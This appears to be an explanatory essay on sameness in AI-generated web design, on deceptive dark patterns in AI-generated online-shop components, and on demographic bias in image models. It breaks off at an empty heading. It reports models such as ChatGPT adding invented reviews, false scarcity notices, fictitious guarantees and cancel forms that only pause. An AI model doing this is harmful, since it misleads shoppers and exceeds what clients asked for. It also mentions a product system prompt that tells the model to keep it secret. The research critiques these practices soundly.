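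Tailwind's indigo is so far only a plausible cause, because nobody appears to have tested it. West is more certain, writing in *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* that "we know exactly why it happens". To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same code, with Tailwind's indigo changed to green for one of them, and then count the colors in the pages each copy writes. A small model would be enough for a first answer. They could also search the public training data of Olmo 3 to see how often indigo occurs compared with other colors.

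Even if indigo buttons spread this way, they would explain only part of the look. Wathan apologized for a flat color on buttons, whereas generated pages have gradients across whole sections and text in Inter. Software companies were also putting purple gradients on their own sites then, so the color had more than one source in the training data. Zuo suggests in *An Accidental Choice, a Butterfly Effect, and the Future of AI Aesthetics* that the trend lasted because many people feel that purple suits AI, as a color both technological and a little mysterious. If the people who compared outputs for AI developers felt the same way, preference training would have made purple even more common.

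Anthropic's demonstration can't distinguish between these explanations. Rajasekaran (2025, *Prompting for frontend aesthetics*) shows pages that Anthropic's model, Claude, made with and without design advice, and reports that those made without it were often white and purple. But even the basic instructions in the sample code tell the model to use Tailwind. An easy first test would have been to run the same requests without mentioning Tailwind. A large drop in purple would point to Tailwind, but even without one, the pattern could still have started there and spread to the model's other code.

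AI-generated flyers also look alike, even though they are images and have no Tailwind class names to copy. 404 Media's *We Are Living in a 'ChatGPT Flyer Pandemic'* describes flyers for surf lessons in California, World Cup parties in France and junk removal in South Carolina. Nearly all have big, bright text on a dark background, arrows, checkmarks and a box of generic icons. Tailwind might therefore explain the particular color of generated websites, but a tool can settle on one look without it.

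### Distributional convergence

Anthropic calls the general mechanism "distributional convergence". Design choices that work on any site and offend nobody dominate the training data, so a model given no direction tends to repeat them, and a low temperature strengthens this tendency. Anthropic illustrates this with pairs of screenshots but gives no counts.

The account fits Inter, a plain and legible typeface, better than it fits purple, which isn't an obviously safer choice than gray or navy. *Designing delightful frontends with GPT-5.4* (Fioca, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's guide for an earlier model, distinguishes frequent patterns that are "proven conventions" from many others that are habits simply overrepresented in the data. A menu at the top of the page is probably a convention, and an indigo gradient a habit. Frequency doesn't distinguish the two, however, and a model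 trained on enough pushy shopping sites will learn manipulative buttons as easily as it learns useful conventions.

### Taste as a list of instructions

Both companies responded by writing down their taste. In its November 2025 article on skills, Anthropic published a short text on typography that rules out Inter, Roboto, Open Sans, Lato and the computer's default fonts. It suggests Playfair Display and Crimson Pro for an editorial feel, IBM Plex for a technical one, and JetBrains Mono, Fira Code or Space Grotesk for the look of code. It also recommends extremes, such as very thin letters beside very heavy ones and headings at least three times the size of the next level down. Anthropic noticed that other aspects of the pages also improved when the model received only the font advice.

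The same article includes a longer, general-purpose text in which Anthropic warns the model that it still tends to converge on Space Grotesk, a typeface Anthropic recommends in another passage. Anthropic's explanation is that a model forbidden its usual choice can default to another common one.

Banning the typefaces a model uses most can make another one just as common. In an invented example, a model picks Inter for 60% of pages, Roboto for 15%, Space Grotesk for 15%, and twenty other typefaces for the remaining 10%. If a ban removes Inter and Roboto and leaves the other proportions alone, Space Grotesk's share rises to 15 out of 25, or 60%, which was Inter's share before the ban. The shares in a real model don't shift this neatly, because the wording of the ban also affects what the model writes next. Putting Space Grotesk on a list of good examples probably raises its share further.

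OpenAI has changed its advice on gradients. In their March 2026 guide, Fioca and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to build atmosphere with gradients, images or subtle patterns rather than rely on flat backgrounds, but not to use a decorative gradient as the main visual idea. OpenAI's *Frontend prompt instructions* for the next model, GPT-5.5, rule out gradient heroes altogether, along with the blurred colored orbs that often float behind them. The hero must be a relevant image or a full-width interactive scene.

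| | Typefaces | Backgrounds | Palettes to avoid | Existing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Avoid Inter, Roboto, Arial and system fonts | Layered gradients, patterns or effects | Purple gradients on white | No exception stated |
| Fioca and colleagues, for GPT-5.4 | Avoid Inter, Roboto, Arial and system fonts | Gradients, images or subtle patterns | Purple on white | Explicit exception: keep the established style |
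| OpenAI, for GPT-5.5 | None named | Image or interactive scene in the hero, never a gradient | Dominant purple, cream, dark blue or brown | Stay consistent with it |

These texts remove bad habits, but they also prescribe new defaults. Fioca and colleagues set out an order for a landing page: brand and promise, one piece of support, more detail, and a final call to action. They want an edge-to-edge picture at the top, the brand name as the loudest text, no cards, and two or three deliberate animations. One of their checks, a sensible one, is whether the first screen could belong to another company once the menu is removed. But if thousands of people use the same text, their pages may share a layout even if the photographs and logos differ.

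### Pasted, installed or built in

Whether these rules reach a given user depends on the product. Rajasekaran tells programmers to add the text to their own system prompt or to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions. OpenAI describes its GPT-5.5 rules as "copy-and-paste instructions". If someone builds a website tool on one of these models without adding these rules, the tool's customers get the model's defaults.

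Skills need less effort. OpenAI's skill runs after a single installation command in Codex, the company's coding tool. Anthropic offers its design skill as an optional plugin and lists 1,134,112 installs, but nobody has published how many pages people have made with it.

Other products come with such rules built in. Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool for making websites, slides and prototypes, on April 17, 2026. Valiukas, in *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, recorded the traffic between browser and server during one session and found that every chat request included a 30,240-character system prompt. The prompt contained a list of AI clichés to avoid and an instruction not to reveal it. Nielsen, in *You Might Debate It — If You Could See It*, quotes four front-end rules from inside Codex. The typography rule matches OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.4 word for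 word, so Codex users automatically received a rule that some programmers have to find and paste in themselves.

### Cream, serifs and rust

Another look soon succeeded the purple one. *The Claude Aesthetic*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes a New Yorker column in which Kyle Chayka describes it. Chayka saw beige and cream backgrounds, rusty orange accents and large serif typefaces (the kind with small strokes at the ends of letters), often with italics for emphasis. He also noted widely spaced subheadings and bars of text like a news ticker. Chayka linked this look to the spread of Claude Design.

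Anthropic also describes this look, but as a tendency of its model. *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* lists a warm cream background near the color code #F4F1EA, serif headlines in Georgia, Fraunces or Playfair, single words in italics, and a terracotta or amber accent. These appear in slide decks as well as web pages. Anthropic considers the style suitable for magazines, hospitality and portfolios, but a poor fit for dashboards, financial products, healthcare and business software. A dentist who gives the model a one-sentence prompt may therefore get a page that looks like a small hotel's. Muzli's *Claude Design, One Week In* reports the same tendency in the previous model, Opus 4.7.

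In October 2025, Rajasekaran advised the model against Inter and listed Playfair Display and Fraunces as good editorial choices. Both typefaces turned up in the new default some months later, but that doesn't prove the advice caused the change. The advice recommends neither cream nor terracotta, and it offers code-like and technical typefaces as well as serifs. Anthropic also describes the look as the model's default, so it appears when nobody has pasted in any advice. The advice could still have had an indirect influence, for example if Anthropic trained later models on pages written with it. Alternatively, people who compared pages for Anthropic may have preferred the ones that looked like magazines. The public documents don't show what caused the change.

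A test by Valiukas is better evidence that a list of bans doesn't remove the look. According to Valiukas, Claude Design's built-in instructions name Fraunces, Inter and heavy gradients among the clichés to avoid. Valiukas asked it for a website for an invented company that runs surfing retreats in Portugal for office workers. The request was about 350 words long and mentioned no colors or typefaces. The model avoided Fraunces but used another serif, Instrument Serif, for the headlines, with a palette of bone, ink and terracotta. This was one session, and a surfing retreat is close to hospitality, where Anthropic thinks the style works. Requests from banks and software firms would be a harder test.

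Anthropic admits that when a user says "don't use cream" or asks for something clean and minimal, Opus 4.8 tends to switch to another fixed palette instead of varying its work. *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* repeats the warning for a later model. In a revised version of the design skill, Anthropic names three looks that generated pages now cluster around: cream with terracotta, a near-black background with one bright green or red-orange accent, and a newspaper layout with thin rules and dense columns. Anthropic tells the model not to use any of them by default, but to follow a brief that asks for one.

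Anthropic says two methods work reliably. The first is to describe the design in detail. Its sample prompt specifies five color codes, the corner radius, the letter spacing and the speed of the button animation. It also asks for some text at 4 to 6 pixels, which hardly anyone could read, so a detailed prompt can still produce a bad page. The second method is to have the model propose four visual directions, each with a background color, an accent color, a typeface and a reason, and let the user choose one before it builds anything. Anthropic particularly recommends the second method for Sonnet 5, because that model doesn't accept a temperature setting, which users could otherwise raise to get more variety.

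Newer Claude models may have less of a house style. In Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the summaries of model-specific guides mention design defaults for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. However, *Prompting best practices* still includes the 2025 text about Inter, purple gradients and Space Grotesk, which programmers can add to their own prompts.

The look has also inconvenienced people who chose cream for themselves. *The Claude Aesthetic* responds to Chayka's mention of off-white and rusty orange with "Well, darn." The designer Naz Hamid reworked a personal site around blueprints, denim and indigo dyes, though indigo was common on generated websites a year earlier. Simson's *The vibes are off* mentions another designer, Ethan Marcotte, who cited Chayka's column when explaining a redesign. The three may not have used AI tools themselves, but their palettes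 lost some of their value because a popular tool gave similar ones to many other people.

### How common is the look?

Most of this evidence consists of examples, and people remember the pages that fit the stereotype. In April 2026, *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns* by Krebs counted such patterns in submissions to Show HN, the part of the technology forum Hacker News where people present things they have made. Krebs asked designers which features they associated with AI and turned the answers into 16 patterns, including a centered headline in the font Inter, purple, gradients everywhere, a small badge above the headline, colored edges on cards, rows of identical cards, and all-caps labels.

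A program opened each site in a browser without a visible window and read its structure and final styles, including fonts, colors and borders. Every pattern had a fixed rule. Krebs deliberately didn't ask a language model to judge screenshots, so the same site should get the same score every time. The results for 1,590 sites were:

| Patterns found | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 347 | 22% |
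| 2 or 3 | 508 | 32% |
| 0 or 1 | 735 | 46% |

After checking by hand, Krebs put false positives at "maybe 5-10%", but didn't say of what. If he meant the sites in the top group, then 17 to 35 of the 347 don't belong there. He may instead have meant that each rule wrongly flags 5% to 10% of sites. In that case, if the errors were independent, between 19% and 49% of sites with none of the patterns would still appear to have at least two, but only about 1% to 7% would appear to have four or more. The 22% is therefore more reliable than the 32%.

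Neither figure measures the share of websites that AI made. People can center a headline or number three steps by hand, and programmers used component libraries before language models did. Krebs had no comparison group, such as Show HN pages from 2019, to show how often human designers produced the same combinations. The forum's users are also mostly programmers, who probably use AI coding tools more than people in other jobs do. The patterns largely describe the purple period, so a cream page with a serif headline could score 0 or 1. The list does include one feature of the newer look, the typeface Instrument Serif, which Krebs's designers named as a sign of AI. Valiukas, writing in the same month, had called it distinctive.

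*Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covers the subject more broadly. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model in ordinary words. The researchers read 13 academic papers and 50 other sources, such as blog posts and forum threads, and one researcher spent a week trying six tools. From this they worked out where designs might become more alike and what harm could follow. Their paper is a risk analysis without measurements, so it can't show how often any of the risks occur.

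Their main example is a landing page for a Japanese retail chain. Models produced a minimalist page with plenty of white space, a plain sans-serif typeface and a predictable hero image, along with an explanation that attributed the minimalism to Japanese cultural preference. But Japanese web design has tended to favor pages dense with information. The models' output therefore combined a global default with a local justification, which could easily convince a shop owner who lacks confidence in design. The example shows that this can happen, but not how often. Measuring that would require generating a few hundred such pages and comparing their density with that of real Japanese shops' websites.

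Shin and colleagues think that speed makes the problem worse. When a tool turns a vague request into a finished page within seconds, the result looks good enough that the user has little reason to question it. The researchers want tools to pause and ask questions first. For a café in São Paulo, a tool might show several local styles before writing any code, instead of the muted minimalism of coffee shops elsewhere. Some tools have moved in this direction. Replit, one of the six the researchers tried, asked for more detail when a prompt was too short, and Valiukas found that Claude Design's instructions call for at least ten questions. Anthropic also reworded its design skill to tell the model to confirm an unclear subject with the client instead of just picking one.

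Shin and colleagues point out that websites were also converging before these tools existed, because of popular frameworks, first Bootstrap and then Tailwind. They expect AI to speed this up because human designers used to make small changes to the standard parts, while models tend to leave them as they are. A team knows when it has adopted a framework, but a manager who describes a page to a chatbot may believe that every option was open, and the company's own style can disappear from its pages without anyone deciding to drop it.

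### A cream and brown bakery

Suppose a bakery has had a cream shopfront, brown paper bags and a brown logo for twenty years. The owner asks for "a website for our bakery", using a tool whose builder has pasted in OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tells the model to limit palettes dominated by beige, cream, brown or espresso. It also forbids pages built from a single family of hues, and cream and brown are roughly light and dark versions of one hue. Before finishing, the model should check the colors in its code and revise the page if it reads as one of these themes. With no other information about the bakery, the tool could well deliver a green or blue site that doesn't match anything in the shop.

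If the owner uploads a brand file or connects the existing website, another OpenAI rule requires the model to keep its work consistent with existing conventions, so the page should come out cream and brown. But OpenAI makes an exception for existing design systems in its rule on card corners and not in its rule on palettes, so it is unclear which instruction takes priority. The advice for GPT-5.4 has a plain exception that covers everything. Anthropic's revised skill is the clearest: "the brief's own words always win".

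An owner who types "our colors are cream and brown" without attaching anything falls between these cases. Exact color codes would help, since a model can follow #5B3A21 more literally than "brown". A photograph of the shopfront would also give the model something to match.

A bare Claude Opus 4.8 might give the owner its usual cream with a terracotta accent even if the owner doesn't ask for cream, and the accountant across the street could get the same. The owner may be happy with the page anyway. A designer might object that customers will take it for a generated site and suggest another palette, but the bakery has the stronger case for keeping those colors, because its customers have known them for twenty years. The designer can help by replacing the model's cream and serif with the bakery's own cream and the lettering from its paper bags.

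### Guidelines that nobody discussed

The bakery's owner would probably never learn that OpenAI's list exists, which is the core of Nielsen's objection. Nielsen imagines a design leader presenting four rules to a team: expressive fonts instead of Inter, a few meaningful animations, no flat backgrounds, and no boilerplate layouts. The team would argue for hours, and some would call the rules too opinionated or too trendy. In what Nielsen calls a "Trojan Horse of craft", teams that would never have agreed to these rules follow them by using Codex, which has them built in.

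Users can override the rules. Anthropic describes Claude as "highly steerable" and reports that results improve as soon as someone names the fonts to avoid. But the surfing site and Anthropic's later warnings about fixed palettes suggest that steering works best when the user already has a definite alternative in mind. It also helps only users who notice the problem. A designer may see at once that a page has too many gradients, but a bakery owner may assume that modern websites look like that.

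A second reply is that familiar pages are good for the people who use them. OpenAI asks for predictable navigation and well-known icons, and wants business tools to be quiet and easy to scan. Krebs, who counted the patterns, doesn't consider them bad, "just uninspired", and adds that a fancy design never showed whether a business idea worked. This is a strong argument for leaving the menu, the search box and the checkout where visitors expect them. It hardly supports a shared palette, since a customer can find the opening hours as easily on a brown page as on a purple one. The argument also counts against one of the hidden rules, because a team building a booking form may have good reason to want the boilerplate layout that Codex's instructions tell the model to avoid.

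Neither reply answers Nielsen's complaint that the team never had the discussion. Publishing the rules helps. Nielsen could criticize the ones in Codex because a blog post linked to them. A team that uses the copy-and-paste versions can review them and delete the ban on brown before anyone builds a page. But Valiukas had to inspect the browser's network traffic to learn Claude Design's rules.

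## Manipulative patterns in generated online shops

A design tool can give an online shop a false countdown, an invented review or a membership form that visitors can't close. These can lead visitors to lose money or give away personal data, while a purple gradient or a cream background does them little harm. *Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the manipulative patterns to the web pages that models learn from, where they are common.

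### Five strategies

Researchers and regulators have given the many forms of deceptive design overlapping names. Gray, Teixeira Santos and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, collected 262 entries from 11 existing lists and reduced them to 65, arranged under five strategies. They call a design a dark pattern if it impairs people's ability to make a free and informed choice, whatever the designer intended. A shoe shop could use all five strategies:

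| Strategy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information | The shop adds a tin of polish to the basket without asking |
| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | Customers can open an account in a minute but can't delete it |
| Interface interference | Uses presentation to favor some options over others | The page preselects the most expensive delivery |
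| Forced action | Demands an extra step before people can go on | Customers have to register before they can pay |
| Social engineering | Exploits cognitive biases and social pressure | A notice says that two pairs are left when the stockroom is full |

Several of the definitions depend on facts about the shop. For example, a low-stock notice counts as deceptive only if it is misleading or false. A design tool writes the notice without knowing the shop's stock, so the notice may be harmless sample text or a lie, depending on whether the shop corrects it before publishing the page.

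### Asking ChatGPT to sell more shoes

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, asked 20 people to make web pages for an invented shoe company with the free version of ChatGPT. Half made a product page showing the company's own shoe beside well-known brands, and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then asked ChatGPT twice for a new version that would sell more of the company's shoes or win more subscribers. Participants had to use their own words, and they couldn't name design elements such as buttons or tell ChatGPT to "force" customers to do anything. The researchers discarded 30 of 50 submissions, some for breaking these rules.

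Six of the 20 first versions contained a deceptive pattern, and all 20 final versions did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The most common were discounts, designs that drew attention to the product the company wanted to sell, testimonials and limited-time messages. In one reply, ChatGPT proposed a countdown timer or a low-stock message to "create a fear of missing out".

The count is somewhat generous because Krauß and colleagues added four patterns of their own to Gray's list, including discounts and putting the company's product first, which they concede are arguable. These four account for 30 of the 101 patterns in the final versions, and without them the average falls to about three and a half. Not every prompt was neutral either, since one participant wanted people to be "more tempted to sign up". The experiment also had no group that asked twice for something else, such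 as a clearer page, so some of the increase may come from revision itself.

Only one of the 20 conversations contained anything like a warning about the risks. In it, ChatGPT suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions", which is advice about the shop's reputation rather than the customer's interests. Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked about the morality of the design, four objected to things like invented reviews and needless urgency.

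As a check, Krauß and colleagues replayed five of the ChatGPT conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. ChatGPT's final pages contained 30 patterns, compared with 22 in Claude's and five in Gemini's. The comparison is biased in favor of Claude and Gemini, because the researchers had picked three of the five conversations for producing the most patterns with ChatGPT. Gemini also sometimes described a change without making it. In one conversation, Claude added what it called "several aggressive tactics" and then advised the user to consider the law and ethics.

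### An audit of 1,080 shop components

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Deception at Scale*. It covered 15 common parts of an online shop, such as the search panel, the shopping cart and the form for canceling a membership. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3) each generated every part six times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,080 components.

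The three conditions differed only in the system prompt, and none of the prompts mentioned deception. The baseline prompt didn't mention anyone's interests. The business version added nine sales targets, such as maximizing revenue, average order size and time on the site. The user version added seven usability rules, such as giving clear feedback and keeping similar tasks consistent.

Chen and colleagues also had the models generate an explanation of each design, covering how the component looked and why, what made it appear, and what people could do with it. The researchers added this step after a trial in which they couldn't judge designs by appearance alone. For example, a sign-up form may look harmless until the explanation shows that the form appears when a customer adds something to the cart and has no close button.

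Four people with a background in interaction design coded the components by hand, using Gray's list. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Lists of patterns that partly overlapped counted as partial agreement. Agreement averaged 0.82, which is good. The analysis kept only patterns that at least two coders had marked. The coders disagreed a lot at first and had to discuss and rewrite their rules, so the final figure shows that they applied the same rules consistently but doesn't show whether the rules were right.

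Overall, 603 components (55.8%) contained at least one deceptive pattern, and 330 (30.6%) contained two or more. The instructions made a large difference:

| Added instructions | Components with a deceptive pattern | Patterns in total |
|---|---|---|
| Usability rules | 168 of 360 (46.7%) | 263 |
| None (baseline) | 189 of 360 (52.5%) | 294 |
| Sales targets | 246 of 360 (68.3%) | 504 |

The increase under sales targets was statistically significant, while the decrease under the usability rules wasn't. The rules were about making a page easy to use, and a manipulative page can be easy to use. Chen and colleagues found that models met the rule on visibility with vividly colored sale banners, which the coders marked as manipulative.

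The type of component mattered even more. All 72 banners for current deals contained a deceptive pattern, as did 95.8% of membership sign-ups and 81.9% of both cancellation and account-creation forms. Order tracking (6.9%) and search panels (5.6%) rarely contained one. Rates varied less between models, from 46.3% for DeepSeek-V3 to 60.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Chen and colleagues compared their results with a 2019 crawl of about 11,000 shopping websites. Social engineering made up 91% of the deceptive patterns on those sites but only 14% of those in the generated components. Interface interference made up 5.6% of the patterns on the websites and 63.2% in the generated components. These figures are shares of the patterns found, so they don't measure whether generated shops are more manipulative than human-made ones.

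Even the difference in style is doubtful. The two largest groups of patterns that Chen and colleagues report are emotive colors and missing information, neither of which Gray and colleagues trace to the 2019 study. The crawl also covered whole sites, which have room for customer testimonials and messages about what other people are buying, while a search panel or a shopping cart has no obvious place for them.

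### Testing the 55.8%

The system prompt told the models to make each component "closely resemble" a real online shop and to avoid placeholder text. A model writing a realistic banner for current deals almost has to invent a discount, and if real banners use urgency, an accurate imitation will too. Chen and colleagues didn't test the models without this instruction. But most people who ask a tool for a shop page want it to look like a real one, so the instruction doesn't make the test unrealistic.

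The coders marked 114 cases of missing information, often a form that asked for an email address without a privacy notice. About two-thirds of membership sign-ups and half of account-creation forms had no such notice. A complete site might have the notice in its footer or on the next screen. Gray's definition of hidden information requires the interface to disguise something relevant or make it seem irrelevant, and a component that ends before the footer may do neither. But visitors would look for the notice on a sign-up form, and someone who pastes the code into a site may not think to add it.

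Another 226 cases concerned color, typically a red, orange or green button. Gray and colleagues count colors as manipulative if they distract people from important information or persuade them to pursue a different goal, but a bright "Buy" button doesn't distract a person who came to buy shoes. The coders relied partly on the models' explanations, such as that red would "create urgency". But a model that has to justify its colors will produce some justification, and marketing advice often uses color psychology. The explanations also don't affect customers, who never see them.

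The explanations also weaken the comparison between conditions. A model's explanation for a red button is more likely to mention sales when its instructions include sales targets. The coders could therefore have marked a button as manipulative in the business condition but not an identical one at baseline. Interface interference accounts for 175 of the 210 additional patterns under sales targets, so this inconsistency could have inflated the increase considerably.

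The published totals put a lower limit on the overall rate. If none of the 340 cases of color and missing information were deceptive, and each was the only pattern in its component, 263 of the 603 components would still contain a deceptive pattern, or 24% of all components. The coders also marked 109 cases of forced registration or sign-in, relying heavily on the models' descriptions of when a form appears. Excluding those as well would leave at least 154 components, or 14%. The real figures are probably higher, because many components had several patterns. Chen and colleagues have published their annotated data, so anyone could do an exact recount.

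The evidence still supports an effect of sales targets, though its size is uncertain. Krauß and colleagues saw a change in the same direction on complete pages, where much of what they counted was concrete, such as countdowns and invented testimonials. The findings on membership cancellation are also hard to dismiss. Some forms included long warnings about what customers would lose, and others offered only a "Pause Membership" button, although the request was for a way to cancel. However, the 55.8% figure should not be quoted as the share of generated components that deceive people.

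All of these models are old by now. Krauß and colleagues used models from 2024, and Chen and colleagues tested four from around early 2025. Comparable counts for models from late 2026 are hard to find, and the rates could have risen or fallen since. More capable models may follow the wording of a request more closely, but they may also be better at meeting a sales target by any means, including manipulative patterns.

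### With and without a sales target

A designer working for a tea shop might ask a tool for a page where customers can cancel their monthly subscription, and say nothing about keeping subscribers. If the tool produces a page that lets customers pause but not cancel, it has departed from the designer's professional ethics without anyone asking it to. The shop's owner may not want this either, since angry former customers write bad reviews.

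There is some evidence that generated online shops contain manipulative patterns, but it doesn't show how often. Chen and colleagues found deceptive patterns in 52.5% of baseline components, but that figure includes the disputed colors and privacy notices. They don't say how many of the pause-only forms came from the baseline. In Krauß's experiment, the six first versions with a deceptive pattern used only interface interference, such as listing the company's own shoe first. The scenario had told participants that the company wanted to promote this shoe, and shops commonly promote their own products.

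Now suppose the owner tells the designer to increase the average order and lose fewer customers, and the designer passes this on to the tool. If the tool adds a false low-stock notice, it serves the client's stated goal by misleading the person buying tea, and the designer has to remove the notice or defend it. There is better evidence for this conflict, because both experiments found more manipulation when the instructions mentioned sales.

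Sales targets don't require deception. The owner could offer a larger tin at a fair discount, or show the delivery cost earlier so fewer people abandon their carts. However, Chen and colleagues' nine rules told the model to maximize or minimize something without setting any limit. The study had no human designers work under the same rules, and a junior designer with such a brief might also have added a countdown. Most clients would assume that a designer won't lie to customers, so they don't put it in the brief. Yang and colleagues found that, in writing tasks, models often miss requirements that the user leaves unstated.

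A company that sells a shop-building tool could also put sales targets into the tool's built-in instructions, where neither the shop's owner nor the designer would see them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) examines a similar arrangement in chat assistants, where the business that runs the assistant gives it a hidden goal that conflicts with the customer's interests. The assistant then harms the customer through fluent advice. In a generated shop, by contrast, the result is visible on the page, so a designer who knows the manipulative patterns can find it.

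### Telling the model to respect human values

In a second study, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce deceptive patterns by changing the system prompt. They used six of the components and two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. One new prompt simply told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design. Another spelled out what to avoid in six rules based on Gray's strategies. A third listed twelve human values as design rules, including privacy, informed consent, trust and autonomy. The researchers adapted these from a framework by Peter Kahn and Batya Friedman. Friedman had earlier written *Bias in Computer Systems* with Helen Nissenbaum. They compared the results with the matching components from the first study, so each row covers 72 components:

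| Added instructions | Components with a deceptive pattern | Patterns in total | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39 (54.2%) | 69 | 11 |
| Usability rules | 41 (56.9%) | 73 | 10 |
| Avoid deceptive design | 35 (48.6%) | 57 | 11 |
| Definition of deceptive design | 33 (45.8%) | 44 | 12 |
| Human values | 28 (38.9%) | 45 | 11 |

The values prompt had the lowest rate, 38.9% compared with 54.2% at baseline, but the overall difference between the five conditions was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). If the prompts had no effect, chance would produce a spread at least this wide about one time in five. The gap between the values prompt and the baseline was 15.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval from −1 to 31, so the result is consistent with a large effect or none.

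The improvement came entirely from Gemini. With the values prompt, the number of its components with a deceptive pattern fell from 22 to 11 out of 36, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. Gemini's drop is large, but it is one comparison picked out of several. The values prompt also did no better than the plain definition when individual patterns were counted, with 45 against 44.

None of the prompts reduced social engineering, which stayed between 10 and 12 cases. Most of the reduction came from interface interference, the strategy that includes the disputed colors. Chen and colleagues report that the rule about helping users feel calm led to neutral palettes, which the coders were less likely to mark. The rule on informed consent led to product cards with a "View Details" button instead of "Buy Now". The tea shop's owner could reasonably object, since "Buy Now" deceives nobody and a weaker button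 may reduce sales. A values prompt can therefore create a conflict with the client without making the page more honest.

Chen and colleagues recommend that developers build such values into their tools by default. The study didn't test prompts that contain both the values and the sales targets, the case that matters most for this proposal. A tool with values in its built-in instructions would receive both whenever a client asked for more sales. Repairing a page afterwards isn't reliable. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o, asked to make website elements less manipulative, removed the suspect code in 45% of cases and sometimes added new deceptive patterns.

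A designer can write a more specific prompt than any of these. For the tea shop, it could require that any stock levels and reviews on the page come from the shop's own records, that every discount be based on a real earlier price, and that canceling take no more steps than subscribing. These rules are easier to check on the finished page than one such as "support users' autonomy".

### What the law forbids and who is responsible

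European and Californian law define deceptive design by its effect. The European Union's Digital Services Act, as quoted in a document from the Dutch consumer and competition regulator ACM (2023), covers practices that distort people's choices "either purposefully or in effect". California's definition applies "regardless of a business's intent". A shop could therefore not defend itself just by saying that it didn't know a tool had added the pattern.

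The legal bans are narrower than the definitions. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interfaces. This covers marketplaces where many traders sell, but normally not a shop that sells only its own products. Such a shop falls under older consumer law, in particular the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which bans false claims that an offer is about to end and, since 2022, fake reviews. The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020 forbids businesses from using dark patterns to obtain consent. It would apply to a misleading request for permission to sell a customer's data but not to a false countdown, which general rules against false advertising may cover.

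Gray and colleagues noted in 2024 that enforcement and case law had not yet settled which patterns are illegal under the general bans, though some cases had given guidance. European authorities and courts had ruled against preselected choices and against making consent harder to refuse than to give. In the United States, Epic Games faced a $245 million judgment over manipulative practices that encouraged purchases in its game Fortnite. A red button is very different from the practices in these cases, but an invented review is plainly unlawful in Europe. Krauß and colleagues point out that the fake reviews also broke OpenAI's usage policy, which forbids generating false reviews. ChatGPT still wrote them for shops that had asked only for more sales.

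Krauß and colleagues asked participants who should be responsible for harm caused by the pages. Seventeen of the 20 named the person who had written the prompts. Two named the shop owner, reasoning that a website's developer only carries out what the owner demands. The law is closer to this second view, since it mostly addresses the business that runs the shop and makes the claims to customers. The designer may still be accountable to that business under their contract. The company that trained the model is further removed, although it is the only one of the three that could change the default for every shop at once.

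The owner also has reason to worry about patterns that customers wouldn't complain about at first. ChatGPT put free shipping, a money-back guarantee and special prices on pages for a company that had never offered them. A real shop that published such promises might have to honor them. In one conversation, ChatGPT suggested awarding loyalty points, "even if imaginary for now".

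## Who appears in generated pictures

A designer illustrating a hospital brochure might ask an image model for "a consultant talking to a patient, photorealistic". The model has to give both people a sex, an age, a skin color and a body, with or without a visible disability, even though the request mentions none of these. Patients who see the brochure will notice these choices.

### What a plain job title brings with it

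Image models learn what a surgeon looks like from captioned pictures, and people who write captions tend to mention what seems unusual to them. They might write "female surgeon" but hardly ever write "male surgeon", so the word "surgeon" alone mostly accompanies pictures of men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites a similar finding that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, applied the label "person" more readily to white and male faces than to others.

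Filtering training data can further change who appears in generated pictures, even when the filter has another purpose. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data of DALL-E 2, its 2022 image model, and a disproportionate share of the removed images showed women. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, models trained on the filtered data sometimes produced more men and fewer women than models trained on the original data. OpenAI compensated for this and loosened its broadest filters for DALL-E 3, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

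An AI-generated picture of a hospital consultant for a brochure would probably show a fairly young man with light skin. For *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions*, two anesthesiologists judged 4,400 pictures of hospital staff from four image models. On average, 68.5% showed men, and the share reached 90% for some leadership posts. Light skin appeared in 70.6%, and fewer than 3% showed anyone over 60.

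The patients would be unrepresentative too. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* compared twelve raters' judgements of 9,060 pictures of people with 29 diseases against the real epidemiology. The pictures misrepresented sex, age and ethnicity, and showed too many people who were white or of normal weight. Many of the hospital's patients might see nobody who looks like them in a leaflet about a disease linked to obesity.

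Disability is harder to assess because auditors have counted sex, age, skin color and occasionally weight, but rarely how often disabled people appear when the prompt doesn't ask for them. OpenAI found that DALL-E 3 strongly associated blindness and deafness with objects that don't represent everyone with those conditions. A designer who asks for a deaf patient may therefore get a picture that prominently shows equipment not all deaf people use.

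### The same prompt in different models

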